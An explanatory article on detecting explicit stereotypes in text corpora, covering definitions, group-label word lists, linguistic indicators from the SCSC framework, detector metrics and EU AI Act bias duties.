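# Detecting explicit stereotypes in text corpora with linguistic indicators, and checking the detectors against human labels

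## What is an explicit stereotype, and why look for one in a text corpus?

An explicit stereotype is a belief about the traits or behaviour of a social group that a sentence states outright, as in "Women can't drive in the rain". Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) write programs to find such sentences in text corpora, the large collections of writing from which language models learn. In *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) score a sentence by its linguistic indicators, which are features of wording that research links to the expression of stereotypes, such as a bare plural noun for the group.

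Görge and colleagues define a stereotype as a mental representation of a social category, consisting of beliefs and expectations about its members' probable traits and behaviour. In the sample sentence, "Women" is the category label, the word or phrase that identifies a social group or a member of it. "Can't drive in the rain" is the content, the behaviour that the speaker attributes to the group. A stereotype needs both. "Women drove home in the rain" is not a stereotype because it only reports an event, and neither is "Nobody can drive in this rain", because it doesn't single out a social group. "She is female and can't drive in the rain" is an intermediate case, since the speaker mentions the category but makes the claim about one person. According to the Social Categories and Stereotypes Communication (SCSC) framework, the theory behind the indicators, such differences in wording make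 a stereotype stronger or weaker.

The analyst decides which groups count by choosing a sensitive attribute (a characteristic used to group people, such as gender, age or religion) and looking only for labels that belong to it.

The definition makes detection difficult because a stereotype is something people believe, while a detector has only a sentence to work from. The survey *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) describes stereotypes as recurrent, socially constructed associations. "Left-handed people can't whistle" has a label and content in the right form, but it is probably not a belief that circulates anywhere. Nothing in its wording separates it from the sentence about women and rain. To tell them apart, a detector needs knowledge of the society in which people write such sentences, and that knowledge changes with place and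 time.

### Neighbouring concepts

Cignarella and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed use "stereotype", "bias" and "prejudice" interchangeably. Görge and colleagues at one point equate prejudice with negative stereotypes, although their footnote defines prejudice as a negative feeling. The table below mostly follows the definitions in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, December 2025), which builds the indicator method into a larger pipeline for cleaning corpora. The entry for discrimination comes from Cignarella and colleagues' survey, and all examples except the first are invented.

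| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit stereotype | A belief about a group's traits or behaviour, stated in the sentence | "Women can't drive in the rain." |
| Implicit stereotype (inferred) | A stereotype that the reader has to supply | "His wife was driving, so of course we ended up in the ditch." |
| Implicit stereotype (corpus pattern) | An association that shows only in counts over many sentences | "Nurse" occurs near "she" far more often than near "he". |
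| Prejudice | A negative feeling towards a group and its members | "I can't stand women drivers." |
| Discrimination | An action that puts a group at a disadvantage | A haulage firm throws away applications from women. |
| Toxic language | Language that attacks or threatens a group, or incites hatred of it | "Somebody should run women drivers off the road." |
| Unequal representation | Groups occur in the corpus with unequal frequency | A corpus has three male words for every female one. |

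"Implicit" needs the most care because researchers use it in different senses. The organisers of DETESTS-Dis, a 2024 competition on Spanish-language comments and tweets, use it for stereotypes that a writer expresses indirectly. Their background page, DETESTS-Dis' *On stereotypes*, cites a 2021 paper by Chiril, Benamara and Moriceau whose title contains an English example: "Be nice to your wife! the restaurants are closed". The joke relies on the unstated assumption that wives do the cooking. Görge and colleagues, in the December pipeline, use "implicit stereotype" for an association that no individual sentence reflects. Psychologists use "implicit" for associations that a person holds without being aware of them, which they try to measure through reaction times. A detector that processes one sentence at a time might catch the joke about the restaurants, but it cannot detect a pattern spread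 over a million sentences, which requires counting.

Unequal representation can also be measured by counting words. Görge and colleagues counted male and female words in Small Heap, a corpus of 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, news and Wikipedia. For two groups, their score is the distance between one group's share of the counted words and one half. It runs from 0, when the groups are perfectly balanced, to 0.5, when only one group occurs. Small Heap scored 0.216 with men in the majority, so roughly 72 of every 100 gendered words were male. This score doesn't show whether a corpus contains stereotypes, since they can be absent from an unbalanced corpus and common in a balanced one.

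Toxic language and explicit stereotypes overlap in practice, since people who attack a group usually also make claims about what its members are like. But a stereotype need not be hostile, or even negative. Cignarella and colleagues give examples such as "Asian people are good at math" and "People with disabilities are always inspirational". They also describe the stereotype content model from social psychology, which places groups by their perceived warmth and competence. Older people are often seen as warm but not very capable, a view that many speakers would express with affection.

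A toxicity filter can't replace a stereotype detector, mainly because a stereotype can be expressed without hostility. Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, has an identity attack category for negative or hateful comments aimed at someone's identity. Llama Guard, another moderation tool, covers stereotypes only in statements that advocate discrimination, use slurs or express hatred. "Asian people are good at math" fits neither description, but it still attributes an ability to people because of their ethnicity.

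Reversed claims are harder to classify. Dataset builders often pair a stereotype with an "anti-stereotype", such as "Women are excellent drivers in the rain", which also attributes an ability to a whole group and is worded much like the original. *StereoDetect*, a 2025 benchmark built to distinguish the two, showed that language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters often misclassify anti-stereotypes. Görge and colleagues left anti-stereotypes out of their tests, arguing that constructed reversals do not resemble the sentences people naturally write when they depart from a stereotype. That is reasonable for an evaluation on ordinary text, but it leaves open how an indicator-based detector should treat a sincere compliment to a group.

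### Why search the training data?

The basic argument for looking is that language models learn stereotypes from their training text and reproduce them. Developers train models to avoid stereotyped output, and Görge and colleagues grant that these safeguards often prevent open repetition. But they cite research in which slight changes to the prompt bypassed the safeguards, and conclude that developers should reduce stereotypes in the data as far as possible. That conclusion does not quite follow, because a model may still learn the associations from patterns across the corpus after every explicit stereotype is removed. In the December experiments, models fine-tuned on cleaned text did not consistently score better on bias tests.

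Dataset builders can also use a detector to document the stereotypes in a corpus and warn later users about them, or to filter the corpus by deleting the sentences it flags. Documentation requires only a decent estimate of how common stereotypes are and whom they are about, and errors on single sentences may partly cancel out. Filtering requires more reliability because each false alarm removes a harmless sentence, perhaps one of the few that mention a small group.

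Cignarella and colleagues focus more on society than on models. They want to use stereotype detection as an early warning on social media, before bias escalates into hate speech and violence. They illustrate this progression with the Pyramid of Hate, a diagram adapted from the Anti-Defamation League. The idea is plausible, but the pyramid is a teaching aid and does not establish how often stereotyped talk leads to hate speech or violence.

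### The duty in EU law

Some dataset builders will soon have a legal reason as well. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act governs the data behind high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the current wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 10(2)(f), providers must examine training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Point (g) also requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they identify.

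These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit;
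- 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU product rules.

The postponement did not change the substance of the duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended paragraphs 1 and 6 of Article 10, deleted paragraph 5 and left paragraph 2 as it was. Paragraph 5 had allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process specially protected personal data to detect bias. A new Article 4a contains that permission and extends it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, without obliging them to look for bias.

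How far these rules require a search for stereotypes is open to interpretation, because Article 10 refers to "biases" and doesn't use the word "stereotype". A search seems clearly relevant if a hiring system's training text is full of claims that women make poor managers, but a stray remark about driving in the same text seems a weak reason for one. Görge and colleagues complain that providers lack practical guidance on how to comply. That complaint still stands, since the legislators' reasons for the delay include the late arrival of technical standards.

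### How the field grew

Stereotype detection is a young field. For their review, *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, November 2025), Cignarella and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for papers from 2000 to early 2025 and retrieved 6,304. Many were unrelated. The most common terms included "autism spectrum" and "motor movement", presumably because clinicians call repetitive movements stereotyped. After removing unrelated disciplines and filtering by keyword, they had 139 papers left. Publications rose noticeably from 2019, jumped in 2021 and kept climbing through 2023 and 2024. The count surely misses papers that use only the word "bias", so it is better evidence for the trend than for the size of the field.

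Gender dominates this literature, mostly treated as binary, while age and sexual orientation get little attention. Of the 15 datasets that Cignarella and colleagues examined, six were in English only and eight drew on social media. Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, argues that NLP researchers largely ignore the social and linguistic mechanisms behind stereotyping. The Fraunhofer group set out to fill a similar gap. In May 2026, Cignarella and Pellegrini were still proposing basic guidelines for research and for building datasets in *An Overview of Current Practices and Recommendations for Working with Stereotypes*.

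There are three broad kinds of detector. A lexicon-based detector checks the words of a sentence against a fixed list of group names or loaded terms. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from human-labeled sentences to separate stereotypes from other sentences. A prompted language model receives the sentence with written instructions and answers without further training. The instructions include a handful of solved examples in few-shot prompting and none in zero-shot prompting. The Fraunhofer method combines elements of all three kinds.

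### How to read a detector's score

Suppose people have labelled 100 sentences and marked 20 as stereotypes. A detector flags 25 sentences, including 15 of those 20. It has therefore raised 10 false alarms, missed 5 stereotypes and correctly left 70 sentences unflagged.

- Accuracy is the share of all sentences it got right: (15 + 70) / 100, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are stereotypes: 15 / 25, or 60%.
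- Recall is the share of stereotypes that it flagged: 15 / 20, or 75%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.67.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each class. The harmless sentences, treated as a class of their own, have an F1 of 0.90, so macro-F1 is about 0.79.

A useless detector can still have high accuracy. One that never flagged anything would classify 80 of these 100 sentences correctly, but its recall would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.44.

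Precision depends heavily on how common stereotypes are in the text. If the same detector, which catches three quarters of the stereotypes and wrongly flags one harmless sentence in eight, is run on 10,000 sentences of which 200 are stereotypes, it finds 150 of them and raises 1,225 false alarms. Its precision drops from 60% to 11%. Real corpora are probably closer to this second case. Görge and colleagues found stereotypes so sparse in Small Heap that they chose their test sentences according to how far existing detectors agreed about them. Precision on such a test set is a poor estimate of precision on the whole corpus.

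The published results cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different languages, kinds of text and definitions of a stereotype, and do not all use the same measure. In the survey by Cignarella and colleagues, the best entries in a 2020 competition on Italian text reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on tweets and 0.72 on news. In 2022, Pujari and colleagues raised F1 on English sentences from 0.66 to 0.74 by training one model on several related tasks at once, with reinforcement learning to guide the training. A 2021 Spanish classifier for stereotypes about immigrants in parliamentary speeches had an accuracy of 0.86.

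Early attempts to ask a language model the question directly went worse. Görge and colleagues cite two studies in which the best accuracy was 56.7% for Alpaca 7B, a small open model, and 65% for GPT-4. Both models are several generations old, and current ones may well do better. But a yes or no from a stronger model would still come without a reason that anyone could check, so Görge and colleagues ask the model only to describe how the sentence names the group and how it words the claim.

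## How do word lists find the sentences that mention a social group?

Running a large language model over every sentence of a corpus is expensive, and many sentences don't mention a social group at all. Görge and colleagues therefore use word lists to choose which sentences to give the model. Their December pipeline splits each sentence into words, looks them up in lists for the chosen sensitive attribute, and keeps the sentence if any word matches. It kept 555,767 sentences from Small Heap for gender, age and religion. No later step checks the discarded sentences, so the detector misses any stereotypes they contain.

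The lists used to find mentions of a social group contain category labels, such as "woman", "teenager" or "Muslim". Researchers have also compiled lists of traits and insults, which help describe what a speaker attributes to a group.

### Traits and insults

Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021), in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, began with 341 words that earlier psychologists had used to measure traits such as sociability, morality, ability and status. Most came in opposite pairs, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". To see how well these words matched the ones people use, they asked 201 Americans to describe groups such as the elderly or the wealthy, using ten single words of their own for each group. The 341 words covered only 20.2% of the answers. They included "thief", for example, but not "robber".

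They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms, antonyms and other related words. This produced 28 dictionaries containing 14,449 words, and some of the dictionaries covered topics that the original theories had left out, such as health and clothing. Coverage rose to 77% of the same answers and reached 84% in a new sample. The 84% is better evidence because Nicolas and colleagues had looked through the unmatched answers in the first sample when deciding which topics to add. Cignarella and colleagues also list a 2022 follow-up in which Nicolas and others proposed a model of the stereotypes that people produce spontaneously.

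Running text is harder to analyze than single-word answers. No word in "Women can't drive in the rain" means "incompetent", so the reader gets the trait from the whole phrase. Group words and trait words can also overlap. Nicolas and colleagues include "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Christian" as trait words, because a participant may well describe some group as mostly Christian. A program that combined their dictionaries with a list of religious labels could count one word as both the group and the trait.

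Bassignana, Basile and Patti built the insult list *Hurtlex* (2018) from an Italian lexicon of hate words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had sorted into 17 categories. They expanded it through databases similar to WordNet, translated it semi-automatically, had experts annotate the result, and tested it on hate speech in social media. Slurs are hard to classify as either labels or traits, because the same word identifies a group and expresses contempt for it. Like a toxicity filter, an insult list misses friendly and neutral stereotypes.

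### Building a list of labels

Most existing label lists are about gender, and Görge and colleagues found several faults in them. Many are short, some count "nurse" as a female word, and one pairs "cow" with "bull". Their own procedure is meant to work for any attribute:

1. A language model receives a definition of a category label, a set of rules, and examples of good and bad words. It writes about 300 words for a group. Because its answers vary, the researchers repeat this 15 times, merge the results and delete duplicates.
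2. Additional prompts ask for plurals and for counterparts in the other groups, such as "groom" for "bride".
3. A program counts how often each word occurs in a reference corpus and removes those that never occur.
4. A person checks the highest-ranked words that remain against six criteria.

| Criterion | A word fails if ... | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | it does not refer to a group of people or a member of one | "cow" for women |
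| Correct | it contains a mistake, such as a misspelling | "godesses" for women |
| Unambiguous | it fits several groups of the same attribute | "parent" for the middle-aged |
| Free of association | it only evokes the group, through a job or a trait | "nurse" for women |
| Simple | it joins a label to a neutral word | "male developer" for men |
| Not a proper name | it is somebody's name | "Markus" for Christians |

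Görge and colleagues tested the procedure against an existing gender list of 222 word pairs, of which 171 met the criteria. The printed version still contains errors such as "godesses" and "adultor". The unchecked lists from GPT-4.1 contained 79.5% of the female words and 84.2% of the male ones, while those from Llama 3.3-70B contained 52.6% and 53.8%. Part of the difference is that Llama's lists were shorter, because it repeated itself more from run to run. It produced 589 distinct female words and 426 male ones, compared with 1,154 and 1,358 from GPT-4.1.

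For the final gender list, Görge and colleagues ranked GPT-4.1's pairs by frequency in Small Heap, once by the male word and once by the female word, and merged the top 300 from each ranking. This left 324 pairs, which the human check reduced to 142. By then the overlap with the reference list had fallen to about 56%. They point out that the words they gained are more frequent in Small Heap than the ones they lost. That is a fair defence of the list for counting mentions of men and women, but a weaker one for finding stereotypes. For example, the new list lacks "stewardess" and "salesman", which are on the reference list and which people have many fixed ideas about.

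Ranking words by frequency worked badly for religion and age. It put vague words such as "community" at the top of the Christian list, above "protestant". Görge and colleagues therefore took the first 100 words the model had written for each group, assuming that it would list the closest associations first. After the human check, the religious lists ranged from 18 words for Buddhism to 75 for Islam, and the age lists from 19 for the middle-aged to 83 for the young.

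This unevenness arises partly because English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists, but the criteria also contribute. The annotator removed "monk" from the Buddhist list because there are Christian monks too, and kept "pratyekabuddha", which few web pages contain. The program found 377 Buddhist words in Small Heap and 16,725 Christian ones. Buddhists are surely mentioned less often than Christians in that corpus, but the list undercounts them.

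### Doubtful entries

One author did all the checking, so there is no measure of how much a second person would have agreed. Judging from the printed lists, a second person would probably have disagreed with a fair number of the decisions.

A plain word lookup can match sentences about the wrong group or about no group at all. "Boomer" is on the list for the middle-aged, although people born between 1946 and 1964 were in their sixties and seventies when the paper came out. "Veteran" is on the list for the old, so a sentence about a 25-year-old veteran counts as a mention of an old person. "Minor" and "primaries", on the list for the young, also match sentences about minor injuries and American elections, and "cardinal", on the Christian list, matches sentences about the bird. "Prior" is on the male list as the counterpart of "prioress", so "prior to the match" counts as a mention of a man.

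Most of these words meet Görge and colleagues' criterion for being unambiguous, which requires only that a word belong to one group of the attribute, even if it has other meanings. "Cardinal" meets it, for example, because no other religion on their list has cardinals. One remedy is word sense disambiguation, in which a program works out which meaning a word has in its sentence. Görge and colleagues mention a 2025 pipeline by Udagawa and others that includes this step, though with only one keyword per group.

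The annotator also treated associations inconsistently, removing "respected" from the words for old people but keeping "venerable", "curmudgeon" and "wrinkled". The paper gives "chaturvedi", an Indian surname, as an example of a word removed from the Hindu list, but the printed list still includes it, along with "trivedi" and "dwivedi". The Jewish list includes "cohen" and "levi". Either the annotator applied the rule about names loosely or the printed list is not the final one.

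Superfluous words in a list do limited harm to stereotype detection, because the language model reads each matched sentence and can discard irrelevant ones, such as the sentence about the bird, though this takes some computing time. They do more harm to the measurement of unequal representation, because the program counts the matches without any further check of the sentences.

Missing words are a worse problem. The printed age lists lack "young", "old", "teens" and "seniors". A printing error may account for one missing word in each list, since each is one word shorter than its stated length, but it can't account for all four. The cut-off at 100 words may have contributed, since 22 of the printed words for the young are school grades, from "first-grader" to "twelfth-graders".

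A bigger doubt is that the religious lists include "christian", "jew" and "muslim" but not their plurals, while the gender and age lists include many plurals. Görge and colleagues explain that some plurals dropped out because they never occurred in the reference corpus. That cannot be why these are missing, because the corpus was a subset of FineWeb, a huge collection of web pages.

How much the missing plurals matter depends on how the program matches words. If it looks up each word exactly, it will skip a sentence that begins "Muslims are" unless the sentence contains another listed word, and so miss one of the most common ways of generalising about a religion. If it first reduces words to their base forms, "Muslims" will match "muslim". Görge and colleagues describe only splitting the text into words and looking them up, which suggests exact matching. But an example in one of their later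 prompts replaces the word "Christians", so they seem to have expected the lists to catch plurals. It is unclear from the paper which kind of matching they used. Anyone who reuses the lists can avoid the problem by adding the plurals.

### How the choice of words changes a measurement

Görge and colleagues checked whether the length of a list affects their score for unequal representation. Starting with the most frequent word for each group, they added one word at a time and recalculated. For gender, additions after the first 30 words changed the score by less than 0.00001, as one would expect when a few very common words, such as "he" and "she", supply most of the matches. The rarer words on the list therefore hardly affect the score, though a different list might give a different score. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the rarer words still matter for finding stereotypes.

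*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias and compared different lists directly. Most of the papers used the lists with word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words from similar contexts lie close together. A researcher can then measure how close words for women are to a set of unpleasant words, and take the result as a sign of how a body of text portrays women.

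In their main example, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, and ran the same test with six published lists of female words. One list consisted of words like "woman", "girl" and "she", while another included "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". The romance results were similar across the lists, but the history and biography results varied widely. The two genres looked alike with some lists and clearly different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would have depended on which list they chose.

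Some of the faults they found are matters of definition. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which may be more common in texts about some groups for reasons unrelated to attitudes. A list for domestic work included "mom", which makes it circular to ask whether women are associated with domestic work. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", which built a stereotype into the list. (Görge and colleagues kept "wrinkled" as a label for old people.) Other faults are less visible, such as differences in how common the words are. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction of the study, confirmed most of the results.

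Picking out sentences does not involve embeddings, so these results don't apply to the Fraunhofer lists, but the practical advice does. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a list came from, comparing it with alternatives, and publishing it in full with the reasons for its contents. Seven of the 18 papers had reused lists from earlier research, in some cases with little sign that anyone had re-examined them. Görge and colleagues published their lists, so readers can see that "prior" is among the words for men. They compared only the gender list with an alternative, because they knew of no comparably extensive lists for the same age and religious groups.

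### When a group word and a trait word occur together

An easy way to look for stereotypes is to combine the two kinds of list and flag every sentence that contains both a group and a trait commonly attributed to it. Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, tested how often such a sentence is a generalisation. They took pairs such as "French" and "rude" from an existing collection, which a language model had generated and native speakers had rated. They searched a large multilingual web corpus for sentences containing both words, taking at most 15 per pair, and collected more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages.

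Three annotators read each sentence without being told which words it had been selected for. They decided whether it contained a generalisation about any group and, if so, whether the writer promoted the generalisation or only mentioned it. For example, "As French they must be rude" promotes a generalisation, while "People think the French are very rude" only mentions one. "My French friends think I am rude" also contains "French" and "rude" but doesn't generalise.

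Across the languages, an average of only 5.9% of the sentences contained a generalisation. The figure was 7.7% in English, 8.7% in Bengali and 1.9% in Hindi. The share was only slightly higher for pairs that native speakers had recognised as real stereotypes (6.5%) than for the others (4.8%). In many sentences the trait describes someone other than the group member, as in an English example about a Nigerian pop singer whose fiancé is untrustworthy.

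A program that counted such pairs would therefore overstate the number of generalisations by a factor of ten or more. Dividing the count by a fixed number wouldn't correct this, because the share of matches that were generalisations differed greatly between groups, and the program would raise more false alarms about some groups than others. The limit of 15 sentences gives rare pairs nearly as much weight as common ones, so the share in the whole web corpus may be different, though it would have to be very different for the method to work.

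Davani and colleagues also trained two language models to recognise the generalisations. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 6 out of 100 on these data, roughly the share of generalising sentences. The trained models reached about 58 overall, with a best result of 70.8 in English and 17.8 in Bengali. So the wording around the two words contains a lot of usable information, much of which a word list cannot capture. This supports Görge and colleagues' approach of using a label list to select candidates and a language model to assess them.

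A generalisation is not necessarily a stereotype. Davani and colleagues deliberately ignored whether anybody holds the belief, so the remark about left-handed people and whistling would count as a generalisation. They suggest combining their classifier with a collection of known stereotypes, which would reintroduce a list at the end of the process.

### What a list misses by design

The detector never sees the stereotypes that the word lists miss, so the losses from the two stages compound. If the lists let through 80% of the stereotypes in a corpus and the detector recognises 75% of those, the pipeline finds 60%. Nobody has published the share that the Fraunhofer lists let through. Görge and colleagues chose their Small Heap test sentences from 10,000 random ones, apparently without applying the lists first, so the recall they report probably leaves out the loss from the lists. One could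 estimate this loss roughly by taking the sentences among those 10,000 that people or models marked as stereotypes and counting how many contain no listed word.

Even a list that is complete by its own criteria would miss some sentences. Görge and colleagues give the example "These bitches don't know how to drive", in which the only label is an insult that is not on the list. Their prompt for generating words begins by telling the model that it is "a neutral and inclusive assistant", which is unlikely to encourage it to supply slurs. Yet the later scoring step checks for derogatory labels, and its prompt uses almost the same insulting phrase as an example. The missed sentences are therefore likely to be among the most hostile. Adding the insults from HurtLex would recover some of them, but many insults are also ordinary words. "Cow", for example, would return to the list for women and also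 match sentences about dairy farming.

Leaving out names is easier to defend, because names can be unreliable signs of group membership. "Jordan" may be a man or a woman, and "Markus" need not be a Christian. Antoniak and Mimno found two published lists of surnames, one for Black Americans and one for white Americans, that both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". A name can still identify a member of a group, and the definition that Görge and colleagues give the model allows for this, with "Laura" as the example. But leaving out names loses fairly little, since a claim about Laura alone is at most a weak stereotype.

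Stereotypes that span two sentences are a harder problem. Davani and colleagues give the example "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!" The nationality is in the first sentence and the trait is in the second, so a search for both words in a single sentence finds nothing. Görge and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their program, using the example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers". The program would select the first sentence, which is harmless, and skip the second, because "they" is not on any list.

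English pronouns partly prevent this problem for gender. "He" and "she" are on the gender lists, so the search usually finds a follow-up sentence about a particular man or woman, and the detector receives the preceding sentence as context. English has no pronouns that mark age or religion. In "My neighbour is a Methodist. Naturally, he disapproves of everything", a search for religious labels finds the first sentence but misses the second, which contains the stereotype.

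## Which features of wording signal a stereotype?

A word list can show that a sentence mentions Methodists, but not that its writer generalises about them. To detect that, a program has to examine the wording, using indicators that come from psychology. Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), in *How stereotypes are shared through language*, reviewed experiments on how people talk about social groups and combined the results in the SCSC framework. They mainly wanted to explain how so many people come to hold the same stereotypes, but they also hoped the framework would be a first step towards programs that monitor bias in ordinary language.

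### What wording does to the idea of a group

Beukeboom and Burgers argue that wording affects three aspects of how people think about a group. The first is entitativity, the degree to which people perceive a category as one coherent group. People who live between 140 and 150 degrees east have almost none, because nobody thinks of them as a group. Hipsters gained it once people began calling them by that name. The second is stereotype content, the traits and behaviour that people expect of the group. The third is essentialism, the belief that those traits are fixed and belong to the group's nature. People can hold such beliefs about women, but also about groups whose membership nobody thinks is inherited, such as plumbers.

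A group needs some entitativity before people stereotype it, since they rarely form a stereotype of a loose collection of individuals. Crawford, Sherman and Hamilton tested this in 2002. When participants learned that a member of a coherent group had behaved in a way that suggested a trait, they tended to attribute the trait to the other members too, but if the person belonged to a loose collection, they attributed it only to that person. Essentialism in turn strengthens entitativity, because people who believe that a group shares a fixed set of traits see this as evidence that it is a real group.

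The framework claims both that speakers who hold a stereotype choose certain wordings and that those wordings create or strengthen the stereotype in listeners. A detector relies mainly on the first claim, because it infers a speaker's belief from their words. But most of the experiments on category labels tested the second claim, by giving people sentences and measuring what they concluded.

### From one act to a trait of the whole group

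For the degree of generalisation, Beukeboom and Burgers borrow three levels from the psychologists Beike and Sherman:

- "This girl helped her mother yesterday" describes one act by one person.
- "This girl is helpful" attributes a lasting trait to one person, which nobody could observe on a single occasion.
- "Girls are helpful" attributes the trait to the whole group.

A speaker can generalise from one person to a group and from one occasion to all occasions. Suppose someone sees a policeman beating a man, but only tells a friend that "Policemen are aggressive". The friend hears the conclusion without the evidence, whereas a description of the beating would have let the friend decide what to conclude.

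People often combine the levels, as in "Lucy helped her mother yesterday; girls are really helpful", where the act serves as evidence for the generalisation. When a sentence contains both an act and a lasting characteristic, Görge and colleagues tell the language model to record only the characteristic. They consider the highest level the most important for detection because people mainly use it to pass on stereotypes they already hold.

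The table lists the wording features the framework covers, with a pair of example sentences for each. Several of the examples come from Beukeboom and Burgers. The last column shows whether Görge and colleagues used the feature for their indicator score in the February 2025 paper, in the December 2025 pipeline, or in neither.

| Feature | Stronger wording | Weaker wording | Used for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
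| Connotation of the label | "Those hooligans sang all night." | "Those fans sang all night." | Both |
| Noun or adjective | "Kevin is a traditionalist." | "Kevin is traditional." | Both |
| Generic, subset or individual | "Germans are punctual." | "These Germans are punctual." / "This German is punctual." | Both |
| Lasting trait or single act | "This girl is helpful." | "This girl helped her mother yesterday." | Both |
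| Abstract or concrete predicate | "She is aggressive." | "She kicks him." | Both |
| Explanation | "The man was crying." | "The man was crying because he'd had a rough day." | February only |
| Signal words | "As always, she was late." | "Unexpectedly, she was late." | Neither |
| Negation | "The garbage man was clever." | "The garbage man was not stupid." | Neither |
| Irony | "What a messy person", about someone with a messy room | "What a neat person", about the same room | Neither |

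### Words for the group

Naming a group can change how people see its members. In work published in 2011 and 2013, Foroni and Rothbart showed people silhouettes of different body types. When the silhouettes carried labels such as "anorexic", "normal" and "obese", people saw smaller differences between bodies with the same label and larger differences between bodies with different labels. Such results are the reason for counting the presence of a category label as an indicator of a stereotype.

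A label can also express an opinion. Beukeboom and Burgers point out that "fans", "supporters" and "hooligans" may all refer to the same football crowd, and that derogatory labels go with more negative beliefs about a group than neutral ones do. Görge and colleagues treat flattering labels, such as "female hero", as strengthening a stereotype too. Connotation is awkward to code because it changes over time. Terms for mental disability have moved from "moron" through "mentally retarded" to "special needs", as polite replacements picked up the associations of the words they replaced. A corpus of web pages and encyclopedia articles may contain uses of a term from both before and after its connotation changed.

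The evidence on nouns comes mainly from a series of experiments that Carnaghi and others published in 2008. People who read that Kevin "is a traditionalist" saw his traditional habits, such as sending Christmas postcards, as more deep-seated and more likely to continue than did those who read that he "is traditional". Participants also expected typically Jewish habits more from someone described as "a Jew" than from someone described as "Jewish". One likely reason is that a noun such as "athlete" puts a person in a class, whereas an adjective such as "athletic" can apply to different degrees.

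In another of these experiments, which tested speakers rather than readers, participants led to believe that athletic ability is genetic were more likely to describe a sporty person as "an athlete" than participants who believed that it comes from training. Children respond to nouns too. In a 1999 study by Gelman and Heyman, five- and seven-year-olds thought that Rose's fondness for carrots would last longer if they heard that she was "a carrot eater" than if they heard that she ate carrots whenever she could. Beukeboom and Burgers report the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from their review whether the choice of a noun makes much difference in ordinary text, where readers have plenty of other information.

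Görge and colleagues classify labels differently from the experiments. Their value "noun" includes nouns with an adjective, such as "a black girl", while their value "other" covers adjectives, pronouns and names. Beukeboom and Burgers give "a Muslim person" as an example of a weak, adjectival label, but Görge and colleagues would count it as a noun. The experiments compared nouns with adjectives, so they don't establish that "he" or "Carlo" is weaker than a noun. A name plausibly weakens a stereotype, but mostly because it picks out an individual, which is a separate indicator.

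### Generic statements

Generic statements, such as "Boys play with trucks", are the most studied of these wordings and probably the most useful to a detector. They are hard to refute. One boy who dislikes trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks", but even many such boys don't disprove the generic version. People also read too much into generics. In a 2010 study using imaginary animals, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman found that adults accepted generics on fairly weak evidence, but when they read a generic without any evidence, they assumed that almost every animal of that kind had the property.

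To test how generic statements affect ideas about people, Gelman and others (2010) and Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) showed preschool children and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented group about whom nobody could have prior beliefs. Each page presented one characteristic. In the 2010 study, some participants got generic statements such as "Zarpies hate ice cream", while others got "This Zarpie hates ice cream" or "This hates ice cream".

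According to Beukeboom and Burgers, participants who were given the generic statements were more likely to expect the same characteristics in new Zarpies and to regard them as inborn and stable. They were also more likely to explain what a Zarpie did by its nature rather than its circumstances. "This Zarpie" had a smaller effect than the generics but a larger one than "This" with no label. In a further study, Rhodes and her co-authors told some parents that Zarpies were a very distinct kind of people and others that they weren't. The first group used more generics when they talked their children through a textless copy of the book. The wording therefore both reflected a belief about the group and could produce one.

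Part of this result is in dispute. Hoicka, Saul and others ran their own Zarpies experiments in 2021, also with children and adults, and found that generics led people to generalise about Zarpies but not to essentialise them. Words such as "most" and "many" had a similar effect. If these findings hold, a generic shows that a speaker is generalising but is weaker evidence that the speaker thinks the trait is fixed. That would weaken the theory more than the detector, because the detector has to find generalisations whatever the speaker believes about their cause.

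Most of these experiments used artificial sentences, but some evidence comes from conversation. In a 1997 study, Harasty recorded pairs of women and pairs of men as they talked for five minutes about women and about men. The pairs used more generic labels and more trait words when they talked about the other sex, and their generic remarks about the other sex were more often negative than positive.

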